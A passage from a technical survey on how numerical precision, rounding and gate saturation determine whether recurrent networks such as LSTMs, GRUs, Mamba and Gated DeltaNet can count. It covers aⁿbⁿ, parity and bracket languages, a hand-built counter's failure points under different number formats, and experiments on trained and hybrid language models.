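Merrill lets the number of bits grow with the length of the input. On strings of length n, each cell's value must fit in O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n. An LSTM counter fits, since it needs only 11 bits when n is 1,000 and 31 when n is a billion.

The LSTM counts at every length if the extra bits only extend the range of representable values, because the gates still round to 1. If the bits also make the fraction more precise, σ(7) eventually stops rounding to 1 and the counter stalls near 1,100. A definition that uses logarithmic precision must therefore also specify how precise the fraction is, or assume that the gates are saturated.

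The argument for this definition is that precision grows very slowly with string length. A 64-bit integer can hold the count for any string that a computer will ever read. But each machine has a fixed precision, so a result under this definition describes a series of machines with the same weights and increasingly wide number formats, like the device in Miller and Chomsky's argument that handles more cases as it receives more memory.

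The definition also rules out a ReLU unit that computes 2h + x for each bit x, which an open range permits. This unit stores the whole string as one binary number, so after n symbols it may need n bits and can take 2ⁿ different values, far more than any counter. An LSTM cell cannot grow this way, because its value changes by at most 1 per step when f is 1 and otherwise shrinks before the update is added. The two definitions can therefore give the same result for the LSTM but different results for ReLU networks.

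### Exact rationals

With exact fractions, range and precision are unlimited, and the difference between the LSTM and the bounded networks disappears. A unit confined between −1 and 1 can start at 1, halve its value for each a and double it for each b. After n a's it holds 2⁻ⁿ, and n b's then return it to 1. In 1992, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used such numbers to encode a Turing machine's entire memory.

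Storing the fraction 2⁻ⁿ in binary takes about n bits, while storing the count n takes only about log n. Weiss and colleagues add that the Turing machine construction reads the entire input first and then computes for as long as necessary, whereas networks in practice perform one update per symbol. Sarrof and colleagues object that a network with infinite precision and sufficiently powerful functions could represent any language, since one number could encode the whole input and a function could return the answer for it.

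Rational numbers also fit the LSTM's equations badly, because the sigmoid of any non-zero rational number is irrational. The table entry therefore assumes gates that rise linearly from 0 to 1. Exact rational arithmetic preserves the logic of the update rule but leaves out both rounding and noise.

Nowak and colleagues warn against treating such results as approximately true of real networks. They find that the Siegelmann–Sontag construction can recognise only some of the regular languages when it uses floating-point arithmetic with a fixed order of evaluation. A finite-precision network may therefore be weaker than the same network with exact arithmetic, even at tasks that a small automaton can do.

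### Merrill's infinitely large weights

Merrill removes the leak in the gates by multiplying all of a network's weights by N and letting N grow to infinity. A gate with input 0.1 has the value 0.52, but multiplying the weights by 100 raises the input to 10 and the value to 0.99995. In the limit, each gate becomes 0 or 1 and each tanh of a weighted sum becomes −1 or 1, unless the input is exactly zero. The network asymptotically accepts a language if its output tends to 1 for every string in the language and to 0 for every other string.

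Merrill measures a network's memory by its state complexity, which is the number of values its state can take in the limit, over all strings of length n.

In an Elman network with k units, each unit is −1 or 1, so there are at most 2ᵏ states at any input length n. This bound is O(1), meaning it does not grow with n. In a GRU, the update gate z becomes 0 or 1, so each unit either keeps its old value or replaces it with −1 or 1, and the number of states is again O(1). Merrill proves that both designs accept exactly the regular languages.

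For the LSTM, the argument runs as follows.

1. In the limit, f and i are each 0 or 1, and g is −1 or 1. The update of a single cell becomes cₜ = a · cₜ₋₁ + b, where a is 0 or 1 and b is −1, 0 or 1.
2. Let Sₜ be the set of values the cell can have after t symbols. If the cell starts at 0, S₀ has one element.
3. Each step can add at most two new values to the set, one above the old maximum and one below the old minimum. So Sₙ has at most 2n + 1 elements.
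4. With k cells there are at most (2n + 1)ᵏ combinations, which is O(nᵏ).

For strings of length 100, an LSTM with three cells can have up to 201³ (about 8.1 million) cell states, compared with 8 states for an Elman network with three units.

The bound on the cells is the same as for k counters, so Merrill concludes that the LSTM, like k counters, cannot accept palindromes with a marked midpoint. The LSTM's languages lie between those of the simplified counter machines that Weiss and colleagues use and those that a machine can recognise in real time with logarithmic space. Merrill originally gave the upper limit as the "real-time counter languages" but later corrected this, because the claim holds only under some definitions of a counter machine.

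*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and others, 2020) extends the classification by sorting saturated networks by two properties. The first is memory, which is constant for Elman networks and GRUs and of order log n bits for LSTMs, where n is the input length. The second is whether a finite automaton with numerical weights on its transitions can describe the network's update. No such automaton can describe the LSTM's update, because the LSTM's gates can respond to its own counters. The quasi-recurrent network can also count, but its gates depend only on the input, so a weighted automaton can describe its update.

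Trained networks have finite weights, so the usefulness of the limit depends on what it implies about them. Merrill proves that if a network accepts a language asymptotically, then for any given length some finite weights make it correct on all shorter strings. For the LSTM counter, these weights need not be enormous. With exact arithmetic, a forget-gate input of 15, and all other parts saturated, the cell ends at about −0.3 after 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's. This is close enough to zero for the network to tell that string from one with an extra b. But the error grows roughly with the square of the string's length, so no single set of finite weights works for every length.

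The limit also excludes any method that relies on intermediate gate values, such as the GRU's repeated division. Merrill acknowledges that trained networks can learn such methods. Adding noise during training seemed to make these methods harder to learn, which is some evidence that the limit describes the more stable solutions.

### Counting without limit, but not odd and even

Diagonal state-space models, such as Mamba, update each stored number by

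hₜ = A(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

where the multiplier A and the increment B depend on the layer's current input but not on its state. If A is always 1 and B is +1 or −1, the entry is a counter. Sarrof and colleagues prove that, with fixed fineness and an open range, such models can handle aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and balanced brackets of one kind.

They also prove that no such model with non-negative multipliers can solve parity, the task of telling whether a string has an even number of a's. The restriction to non-negative multipliers applies to Mamba and, as of 2024, to every design they surveyed in which A depends on the input. Oddly, a network can count without limit yet fail at a task that a two-state automaton can do.

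Later layers can detect whether the count is zero but not whether it is odd, because each layer normalises the state before passing it on, dividing all the entries by a measure of their overall size. Suppose one entry holds the count n and another holds 1. Dividing by √(n² + 1) gives (0, 1) for n = 0 and about (0.71, 0.71) for n = 1. For n = 1,000 and n = 1,001, both pairs round to (1, 0) when p = 8. On a long run of a's, the normalised output therefore converges, whereas parity requires it to keep alternating.

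Training results were consistent with the theorem. Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on strings of up to 50 symbols and required it to be right at every position. On parity, the best model with up to three layers got 91 per cent of new strings of those lengths right, but only 17 per cent of strings with 51 to 100 symbols. Mamba also learned eleven regular languages that do not require this kind of counting, and it was nearly as accurate on the longer strings.

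### The same model with different arithmetic

Nowak and colleagues show that a network that fails with limited precision and an unlimited range does not necessarily fail with a fixed number of bits. Sarrof and colleagues reason that it must, because also limiting the range makes the format more restrictive, and they describe their negative result as "highly robust".

The impossibility holds for floating-point numbers, and the reason is easy to see when the input is a run of the letter a. Each stored number z becomes az + b, rounded after the multiplication and again after the addition. If the coefficient a is not negative, each of these operations preserves order, so increasing z never decreases the result.

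Now let the network read only a's, so that the first layer repeats the same update. The number can then never reverse the direction of its first change. Since it can take only finitely many values, it eventually stops changing. The second layer then receives a constant input, so it eventually stops changing too, and the same holds for each later layer. From some length onwards, the network's answer stays the same, so it cannot be right for both n and n + 1.

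This argument fails for unsigned integers that wrap around, because the largest value plus 1 is 0, so addition no longer preserves order. Nowak and colleagues give a model with one layer and a single 4-bit number, from 0 to 15, that starts at 15. The multiplier is always 1, and the model adds 8 for each symbol it has to count and 0 for every other symbol. The number alternates between 15 and 7, because 15 + 8 wraps to 7 and 7 + 8 is 15. The model accepts if the number ends at 15, which happens exactly when the count is even, whatever the length of the string.

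The robustness claim is flawed because restricting a network to fewer values can add abilities as well as remove them. With wrap-around, repeatedly adding 1 eventually returns to the starting value, which never happens with ordinary integers. Sarrof and colleagues do specify a number format for their 2024 theorem, so Nowak and colleagues are not quite fair in saying that it relies on an unstated assumption of floating-point arithmetic. The specified format has an unbounded range, so values cannot overflow. The theorem holds for that format but does not extend to every format with fewer values.

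The number of bits also doesn't determine whether the model can do parity. If the same 4-bit number stayed at 15 instead of wrapping, the update would preserve order again, and the model could not do parity.

If a network adds 1 instead of 8 to a p-bit number at each step, the number holds the count modulo 2ᵖ, the remainder after division by 2ᵖ. Adding larger powers of two gives smaller powers of two as moduli. Nowak and colleagues claim in their abstract that there is a counter for every even modulus, but their proofs do not support this. They show that a diagonal model, with either floating-point numbers or wrapping integers, can test whether a count is divisible by k only if k is a power of two, which rules out 6 as well as 3. This is because repeating an update of the form az + b modulo 2ᵖ leads either to a constant value or to a cycle whose length is a power of two.

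Negative multipliers also let a network compute parity. With floating-point numbers and a multiplier of −1, a stored value alternates between 1 and −1. A single such layer cannot count modulo 4, but two can. Nowak and colleagues give the same algebraic limit for floating-point models with signed multipliers and for models with wrapping integers. They conclude that both kinds of model can recognise the same languages and differ only in how many layers they need.

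### Rounding as part of the program

Arithmetic rules can make a linear network non-linear. Nowak and colleagues consider integer arithmetic that replaces any result outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. Suppose the range is −7 to 7, and a linear update ends by subtracting 7 and then adding 7, which has no effect in exact arithmetic. If the computer applies the limit after each step, −3 becomes −7 instead of −10 and then 0, while 3 becomes −4 and then 3 again, so the two steps together act as a ReLU. Under these rules, a recurrent network with a purely linear formula can therefore simulate any finite automaton, although a 2024 theorem by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal implies that linear networks cannot.

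In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), ordinary rounding is enough to produce parity. The example concerns Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design in which each new number can be a mixture of several old ones. For each a, the network multiplies a pair of numbers by the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and rounds each product to two decimal places:

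- From (0.12, 0.15), the products are 0.04 + 0.07 and 0.06 + 0.10, which gives (0.11, 0.16).
- From (0.11, 0.16), they are 0.04 + 0.08 and 0.05 + 0.10, which gives (0.12, 0.15) again.

The pair alternates forever, so the network can recognise even-length strings of a's. In exact arithmetic, the pair would move once, to (0.1152, 0.1536), and then stay there. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that linear networks with matrices of this kind, which have no negative eigenvalues, cannot recognise parity, but their proof assumes exact multiplication. The order argument for diagonal models does not apply either, because it concerns one number at a time, and here one number rises whenever the other falls.

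The same paper reports an experiment in which Gated DeltaNets without negative eigenvalues learned to track variables through repeated additions modulo a fixed number. After training on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, they remained accurate on sequences of up to 64,000 assignments. This result is hard to reconcile with the theorem for exact arithmetic if that theorem is a guide to real networks. The experiment does not show that the trained networks exploit rounding, because it measured only their answers, and the alternating pair is a hand-built example.

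## Where does an exactly built counter fail?

We can see what a number format does to a counter by starting with a network that has no errors of its own. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built such an LSTM for aⁿbⁿ by hand in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, following the general recipe of Weiss and colleagues. They call it the golden network and state that it can be shown to be correct for any n. On a real computer, it fails at a length we can calculate, and the language it accepts depends on how the computer rounds.

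### The golden network

The network reads a string and predicts the next symbol at each step. It has three cells and three inputs, one each for a, b and a marker that opens and closes every string. At each step, the input for the current symbol is 1 and the others are 0. All weights are 0 except these:

- The input and forget gates have a bias of 127, so they take the same value at every step.
- The third entry of the candidate g receives 127 on an a and −127 on a b. The first two entries receive 127 on the marker.
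- Each entry of the output gate receives 127 on its own symbol (the marker, a or b, in that order) and −127 on the other two.

With both gates at 1, the cell update becomes cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + gₜ. The opening marker sets the first two cells to 1, where they stay. The third cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's.

The output gate lets only one cell through at a time. After a b, it lets the third cell through, and the last layer predicts another b if the count is positive. When the count reaches zero, all three outputs are zero, and the last layer's biases alone predict the end of the string. To use the network as a recogniser, we can combine it with the three-state control from the table for aⁿbⁿ and accept a string if it ends in the b-phase with the third cell at zero.

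The construction needs gates of exactly 1, but in exact arithmetic the sigmoid never reaches 1. It does with rounding: σ(127) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹²⁷), and e⁻¹²⁷ is about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶. The next 32-bit floating-point number above 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ away, so the denominator rounds to 1 and so does the gate. An input of 18 would be enough for 32-bit numbers, and 38 for 64-bit ones. Lan and colleagues chose 127 because it is the largest integer that fits in 7 bits, and they also wanted weights with a short description.

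Rounding therefore makes the gates exact, but it also limits how high the network can count. With exact arithmetic, the gates would be slightly off and the count would leak, so the network is correct for every n only if the gates are rounded and the count is not. The number format used by Sarrof and colleagues meets this condition because it fixes the spacing between numbers but not their range, while no format with a fixed total number of bits can meet it.

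Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, formally prove that some small networks are accurate "for any input sequence". These proofs follow the network's equations, so they hold on a computer only as far as its arithmetic agrees with those equations. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, use golden networks for six languages. They built two of these by hand, for nested sums and for a fragment of English, and verified their performance empirically, which gives weaker support than a proof.

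### The counter that stalls

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every integer up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones from there to 2²⁵. In the earlier example from Nowak and colleagues, 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 2²⁴ because the sum lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds a tie to the one whose last significant binary digit is 0. Once the golden counter reaches 16,777,216, each further a leaves it unchanged, but subtracting 1 still works because 16,777,215 is representable.

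This is enough to work out the language:

1. If n is at most 2²⁴, the cell holds n after the a's, and it returns to zero after exactly n b's.
2. If n is larger, the cell holds 2²⁴ after the a's, and it returns to zero after exactly 2²⁴ b's.
3. The three-state control rejects any string with an a after a b.

The network therefore accepts aⁿbⁿ for n below 2²⁴, and aⁿ followed by 2²⁴ b's for every n from 2²⁴ upwards. This is a regular language, and its smallest automaton has 33,554,434 states. The shortest string that the network gets wrong has 2²⁴ + 1 a's and 2²⁴ b's, or 33,554,433 symbols. Lan and colleagues tested every n up to 1,500 and found no errors, but the first error occurs at an n more than 11,000 times larger.

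A small change in the rounding rule gives a different language. Suppose ties round away from zero, so that 2²⁴ + 1 becomes 2²⁴ + 2. Subtracting 1 for a b then gives 2²⁴ + 1, which rounds back up to 2²⁴ + 2. The cell's value can no longer decrease, so the network accepts only the finite set of strings aⁿbⁿ with n from 1 to 2²⁴.

Under the usual rounding rule, a counter that repeatedly adds 1 in a floating-point format with p significant binary digits stalls at 2ᵖ. The format's range hardly matters. A 32-bit floating-point number can be as large as 3.4 × 10³⁸, but adding 1 stops changing the count long before that.

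Integers behave differently because they have a hard limit. A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and the overflow rule determines what happens when 1 is added to 127. If the arithmetic clamps, 127 + 1 gives 127, and the counter stalls as before. If it wraps, 127 + 1 gives −128, and the count continues from there. After n a's and m b's, a wrapping counter is at zero exactly when n − m is a multiple of 256.

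| Storage of the third cell | Accepts n a's then m b's (m ≥ 1) if | Length of the shortest error |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (8 significant digits) | m = n or 256, whichever is smaller | 513 |
| float16 (11 digits) | m = n or 2,048, whichever is smaller | 4,097 |
| float32 (24 digits) | m = n or 2²⁴, whichever is smaller | 33,554,433 |
| float64 (53 digits) | m = n or 2⁵³, whichever is smaller | about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
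| 8-bit integer, clamped | m = n or 127, whichever is smaller | 255 |
| 8-bit integer, wrapping | n − m is a multiple of 256 | 256 |

All six languages are regular and come from the same weights. For float64, the limit matters little in practice, since a computer reading a billion symbols per second would need 104 days to reach 2⁵³.

The two integer counters have about the same breaking length but make opposite kinds of error. Like the byte machine described earlier, the clamped counter rejects aⁿbⁿ for every n above its maximum. The wrapping counter accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n, because each b exactly undoes one a. Its only errors are accepting strings it should reject, such as 257 a's followed by one b. A test that checked only its final verdicts on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ would therefore find no mistakes.

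### The counter that leaks

The golden network's gates are exactly 1 because its designers chose very large weights. With smaller weights, the forget gate f stays below 1, so the cell leaks and its count never exceeds 1/(1 − f), as described earlier. Suppose the steps are exactly +1 and −1 and the arithmetic is exact. After n a's the cell holds

cₙ = 1 + f + f² + … + fⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f)

If n b's follow, the a's shrink by a further factor of fⁿ, while the b's add up to −cₙ. The final value is

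fⁿcₙ − cₙ = −(1 − fⁿ)²/(1 − f) ≈ −n²(1 − f)

The final count for aⁿbⁿ is negative because the a's have had longer to fade than the b's. It reaches −1 when n is about 1/√(1 − f). At that length, aⁿbⁿ⁻¹ ends at zero, so the network treats it as balanced. The LSTM that Lan and colleagues trained for comparison eventually makes this mistake.

Since 1 − σ(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ), both limits follow from the input x to the forget gate:

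| Input to forget gate | Highest possible count | Off by one near n = |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 149 | 12 |
| 7 | 1,098 | 33 |
| 10 | 22,027 | 148 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 1,808 |

The exact formula confirms the approximation. For an input of 5, the cell ends at −0.90 when n is 12 and at −1.04 when n is 13. For an input of 10, it ends at −0.99 when n is 148 and falls below −1 when n is 149. A readout that rounds the final value to the nearest integer fails earlier, at n = 9 for an input of 5 and n = 106 for an input of 10.

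The error therefore appears long before a stall, at around the square root of the highest possible count. In a format with p significant bits, the closest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻ᵖ, so a forget gate that does not round to 1 loses at least 2⁻ᵖ of the count per step. By the formula, the count is then off by one by about n = 2^(p/2). For 32-bit numbers this is 4,096, compared with a stall at 16.8 million. A 32-bit counter with constant gates can thus count into the millions if its forget gate is exactly 1, but otherwise fails within a few thousand symbols.

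Storing the count at lower precision can offset the leak. Suppose each update is calculated in 32 bits but stored in bfloat16, and the gate input is 10. From a count of 100, the next a gives 100.9955, which bfloat16 rounds to 101. The same happens at every step up to 256, where the counter stalls. After 256 a's and 256 b's, the cell ends at about −0.00005, whereas with exact arithmetic it would end at −2.9. The lower-precision counter therefore works on longer strings, although its readout must allow a small tolerance around zero.

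A different error occurs when the upward and downward steps differ in size. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 but falls by only 0.98. After n a's and n b's, a surplus of 0.01n remains, so the count is off by one at about n = 100. This error grows in proportion to n instead of n² and has the opposite sign, so the network begins to accept strings with one b too many.

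Measured decay rates suggest that many state entries in current language models would be poor counters. Khilar (2026), in *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches*, measured 1/(1 − f), where f is the decay factor, in five trained models with Mamba layers. Most entries decay within a few tokens, and 1/(1 − f) is 1,000 or more for at most 5 per cent of them. An entry for which it stayed at 1,000 would be off by one after about 32 steps. But Mamba's decay factor depends on the input, so a model could still set it close to 1 on the symbols it counts.

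Small errors in f can also have large effects when f is close to 1. In the 27-billion-parameter model examined in *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026), 1/(1 − f) reaches 44,000 to 62,000 tokens in some layers. Lowering f by 0.1 per cent would reduce a value of 50,000 to about 1,000. The paper reports that random noise of 0.1 per cent in f produced a 22 per cent error in the state. Errors that entered before the squashing function did much less harm, for the same reason that large gate inputs protect the golden network.

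### Spreading the count over several units

If one unit can hold only a limited count, several units might hold the digits of a larger count. Weiss and colleagues consider this for the Elman network, whose state stays between −1 and 1. They read a positive unit as the digit 1 and a negative unit as 0, so three units can represent the numbers from 0 to 7.

They prove that a single-layer Elman network cannot use such a counter to count both up and down. Before tanh, each unit adds a contribution from the current symbol to a contribution from the old state, and tanh preserves the sign of the total. Consider the middle digit:

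1. From 1 (001), the "up" symbol must lead to 2 (010) and the "down" symbol to 0 (000). The old state contributes the same amount in both cases, so "up" must contribute more to the middle unit than "down".
2. From 3 (011), "up" must lead to 4 (100) and "down" to 2 (010). Now "up" must contribute less to the middle unit than "down".
3. Each symbol's contribution is a fixed number, so both conditions cannot hold.

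The proof still works if the network has any number of additional units to help with the carrying.

Weiss and colleagues have a weaker result for a counter that only goes up. Suppose three units store the count in binary, each at −1 or 1. The numbers 3 and 4 differ in every binary digit, as do 1 and 6, so the contributions of the old states cancel when we add the two cases in a pair. Counting up from 3 and 4 gives 4 and 5, which both have a middle digit of 0, so the symbol's contribution to the middle unit, including the bias, must be negative. Counting up from 1 and 6 gives 2 and 7, which both have a middle digit of 1, so the same contribution must also be positive, which is impossible. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this proof does not cover networks with additional units, at least not without further assumptions.

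Neither proof rules out counting up to a limit. A machine that counts up and down between 0 and 7 is a finite automaton, and the older constructions by McCulloch, Pitts and Minsky give a network for any finite automaton. Such a network must represent the count differently, possibly with many more units. The proofs also don't cover the GRU or the LSTM, where gates multiply the old state and the effect of a symbol can depend on the current count.

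Weiss and colleagues also doubt that training would find a binary counter that works beyond the training lengths. Counting to 100 takes seven binary digits, so a network trained only that far has never had to carry into an eighth. The eighth digit has its own weights, and nothing in the training data would set them correctly. The single LSTM cell doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same addition at every count.

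### Rounding in current language models

Some current language models are hybrids. They combine attention layers, which store new vectors for every token, with recurrent layers such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, whose state has a fixed size. Engineers often store each number in this state in 16 or even 8 bits to save memory. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) points out that the computer rounds each stored attention vector once, but rounds the recurrent state again after every token.

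In *Lost in Rounding*, Weng, Chen and Liu (2026) measured the effect on six open hybrid models. They gave each model 590 competition mathematics problems and stored the recurrent state in either 32 bits or bfloat16, changing nothing else in the model. In both cases the software calculated the updates in 32 bits, and they limited answers to 32,768 tokens. For the five models that bfloat16 affected, they also tried stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

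The last two columns give results for 32-bit storage, ordinary bfloat16 and bfloat16 with stochastic rounding, in that order:

| Model | Answer length, bfloat16 relative to 32-bit | Answers cut off at the limit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 1.20 | 1 / 31 / 0 | 89.3 / 88.8 / 89.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 1.19 | 0 / 17 / 0 | 90.0 / 90.5 / 90.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 1.08 | 36 / 81 / 41 | 92.5 / 87.3 / 92.2 |
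| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 118 / 223 / 111 | 85.6 / 70.8 / 87.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.07 | 16 / 24 / 15 | 95.9 / 94.6 / 96.1 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 1.01 | 26 / 27 / – | 92.9 / 93.4 / – |

Five of the six models wrote longer answers, and two became significantly less accurate, mainly because more of their answers hit the token limit. Weng and colleagues then reran the Qwen3.5-9B problems that had hit the limit under either format, this time with a limit of 128,000 tokens. This cut the accuracy gap from 14.7 to 6.9 percentage points. With bfloat16, 93 answers still did not finish, compared with 44 for 32-bit storage. Of the 93, 79 had begun repeating the same text exactly.

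Stochastic rounding uses the same 16 bits, yet it removed the increase in length in four of the five affected models. The main cause is therefore probably the systematic bias of ordinary rounding rather than the coarseness of the format. The evidence is limited, since most settings had only one run and all runs used one version of one software system. It is also unclear why Falcon-H1R-7B showed no effect and why Nemotron-3's answers stayed about 5 per cent longer even with stochastic rounding.

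The proposed mechanism is closely related to the stalled counter. Khilar proves that ordinary rounding discards any update smaller than half the gap between neighbouring stored values. In bfloat16, a value that should fade by less than about 0.2 per cent per token may therefore never fade. This helps a leaking counter, as in the bfloat16 example above, but harms a language model that relies on old values fading. The account is still incomplete, because applying stochastic rounding only to the slowest-fading eighth of the recurrent units in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had no detectable effect, although these units should be the most affected.

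The choice of format is easy to overlook because the software can make it by default. Weng and colleagues found that if a Qwen3.5 configuration file doesn't specify the format, one widely used program for running these models stores the state in 32 bits, while another normally uses bfloat16. Two people could therefore run the same published weights as different finite automata. *ReplaySSM* (2026) proposes updating a high-precision copy of the state and using a low-precision copy only for computing outputs, so that the low-precision rounding doesn't feed back into the state.

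None of these experiments tests whether a model can count. Stochastic rounding would not fix the golden counter. Once the cell reached 256 in bfloat16, each *a* would add 0 or 2 to it with equal probability. The count would be right on average, but by Khilar's formula it would typically be off by about 10 after 100 more *a*'s, so whether the network accepted a long string would depend on the random draws.

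## How far do trained networks count?

With 32-bit numbers, the golden network for aⁿbⁿ makes its first mistake when n is almost 17 million. Networks that learn their weights from examples usually fail when n is between a few dozen and a few hundred. Most of the experiments behind this finding date from 2001 to 2024 and use very small networks, often with ten units or fewer. Researchers largely agree on how far such networks count but disagree about why they fail at larger n.

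Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores the network's answers on a set of example strings, and gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight slightly to lower the loss. Researchers then test for length generalisation, or correct behaviour on strings longer than those in training. In many of these experiments, the network reads a string and predicts which symbols can come next. For aⁿbⁿ, it should predict the end of the string after exactly n b's.

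### Counting up once and down once

In 2001, Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. According to *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018), these LSTMs generalised better than earlier recurrent networks and learned to count up and down in their cells. One unit was enough for aⁿbⁿ and two for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units each to accept or reject strings. For aⁿbⁿ, they trained with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, then began to reject aⁿbⁿ and accept aⁿbⁿ⁺¹. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39, well inside its training range. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, they trained with n up to 50. The LSTM was correct up to n = 100, while the GRU accepted a string of nine a's, ten b's and twelve c's.

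The LSTM also scored 100 per cent on 1,000 random test strings for aⁿbⁿ, but these strings had at most about 200 a's, so the test did not include the lengths at which the network fails.

Weiss and colleagues attribute the counting error to gates that are not fully saturated, which make the cell's steps up slightly larger than its steps down. A difference of about 0.4 per cent between the two would put the count off by one near n = 256.

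Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs under different conditions and tested each network on every string of the language, in order of length, until the network had made five mistakes. Networks did better when all training lengths were equally common and when the range of lengths was wider. Extra units made training more stable but did not reliably increase the length at which networks failed. Ten runs on aⁿbⁿcⁿ that differed only in their random starting weights reached a similar loss but failed at different lengths. A network with 36 units, tested on 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, predicted the end of the string three b's too early.

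### Brackets

The count for balanced brackets can change direction any number of times, whereas for aⁿbⁿ it rises once and falls once. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, trained LSTMs with three units on 10,000 balanced strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. Nine of ten LSTMs made no mistakes and the tenth made one. The median GRU got 84 per cent of the strings right, and the median Elman network 7 per cent.

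They also mixed six kinds of brackets and required each kind to balance separately, so ([)] is correct. This takes six counters but no stack. The median LSTM got 98 per cent of the longer strings right, and in one network six of the eight cells tracked the six counts.

Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform "unbounded dynamic counting", but strings of at most 100 symbols are weak evidence for that. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) repeated the bracket task with single-cell networks and added 100 test strings of 1,000 symbols. None of the ten LSTMs or ten GRUs got any of these strings completely right. One ReLU network got four right, although ReLU networks did worse than LSTMs on average.

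On average, LSTMs made their first mistake at symbol 917, ReLU networks at 872 and GRUs at 473. These positions depend partly on the shape of the strings, because the network only has to predict whether a closing bracket or the end of the string can come next. An error of one in the count therefore has no effect while the count is in the hundreds, but causes a mistake when the count returns to zero.

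El-Naggar and colleagues therefore also built strings of 2,000 symbols in which j opening brackets and then j closing brackets repeat, with j from 10 to 1,000. These strings can help to tell a leaking counter from one with unequal steps:

- If the forget gate f is slightly below 1, each block of j opening and j closing brackets adds an error of about j²(1 − f). There are 1,000/j blocks, so the total is about 1,000 · j · (1 − f), which grows with j.
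- If the steps up and down differ by δ, the total is 1,000 · δ for every j.

The LSTMs did better with small j, as we would expect if their counts leaked. With j = 500, most of them failed shortly before symbol 1,000, because the count had returned to zero too early. Most ReLU networks failed exactly at symbol 1,000, where a count should have been zero but was still positive. The GRUs failed soon after the first closing bracket.

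### 3,360 attempts at aⁿbⁿ

Lan and colleagues tested whether poor training settings could explain these results, using an LSTM with three units, the same size as their golden network. They trained it 3,360 times, once for each combination of four training set sizes, five random seeds, two ways of choosing the starting weights, four rates of dropout (switching off random units during training), three rules for stopping early and seven forms of regularisation (adding a penalty to the loss to discourage the network from fitting accidents of its training data).

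The strings came from a random process that adds another pair of symbols with probability 0.7 and otherwise stops. In the best run, the largest n in training was 21. The network was correct up to n = 72, and at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

Lan and colleagues chose the best run by its loss on a separate validation set, which contained every n from 22 to 71, and the chosen network failed just after the end of that range. The validation strings influenced which network was chosen, although they were not used to train its weights. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of generalisation to more than three times the training length.

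The table gathers the main results. For the bracket tasks, the training range is the length of the whole string.

| Source | Network and task | Training range | First error | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | LSTM, aⁿbⁿ | n ≤ 100 | just above n = 256 | Accepts one b too many |
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU, aⁿbⁿ | n ≤ 100 | n = 39 | Accepts one b too many |
| Weiss and colleagues | LSTM, aⁿbⁿcⁿ | n ≤ 50 | just above n = 100 | Accepts one b too many |
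| Weiss and colleagues | GRU, aⁿbⁿcⁿ | n ≤ 50 | n = 9 or below | Accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |
| Suzgun and colleagues, 2018 | LSTM with 36 units, aⁿbⁿ | n ≤ 50 | n = 1,000 or below | Predicts the end three b's early |
| Suzgun and colleagues, 2019 | LSTM, brackets | ≤ 50 symbols | One error in ten runs, up to 100 symbols | Not specified |
| El-Naggar and colleagues, 2022 | LSTM, brackets | ≤ 50 symbols | Symbol 917 of 1,000 (average) | Count returns to zero too early |
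| El-Naggar and colleagues, 2022 | ReLU, brackets | ≤ 50 symbols | Symbol 872 of 1,000 (average) | Mostly, count stays above zero |
| El-Naggar and colleagues, 2022 | GRU, brackets | ≤ 50 symbols | Symbol 473 of 1,000 (average) | Fails soon after closing brackets begin |
| Lan and colleagues, 2024 | LSTM, aⁿbⁿ | n ≤ 21 | n = 73 | Accepts one b too few |

### The number format is not the cause

All these failures occur at counts far below the limit of the number format. The golden counter stalls at a count 65,536 times as high as the 256 that the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues reached. That LSTM's errors also don't match a stall, because it accepts strings with too many b's, while a stalled counter accepts strings with too few.

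Coarse rounding of the gates doesn't explain the failures either. If a leak alone caused the error at n = 73 in the network of Lan and colleagues, its forget gate would be about 0.9998. With a gate set to the closest 32-bit number below 1, the network would have counted correctly up to about n = 4,096, so 32-bit precision allowed a much better gate than the one the network learned.

Running the same trained weights with 64-bit numbers, the test that Miller and Chomsky's comparison suggests, would check this directly.

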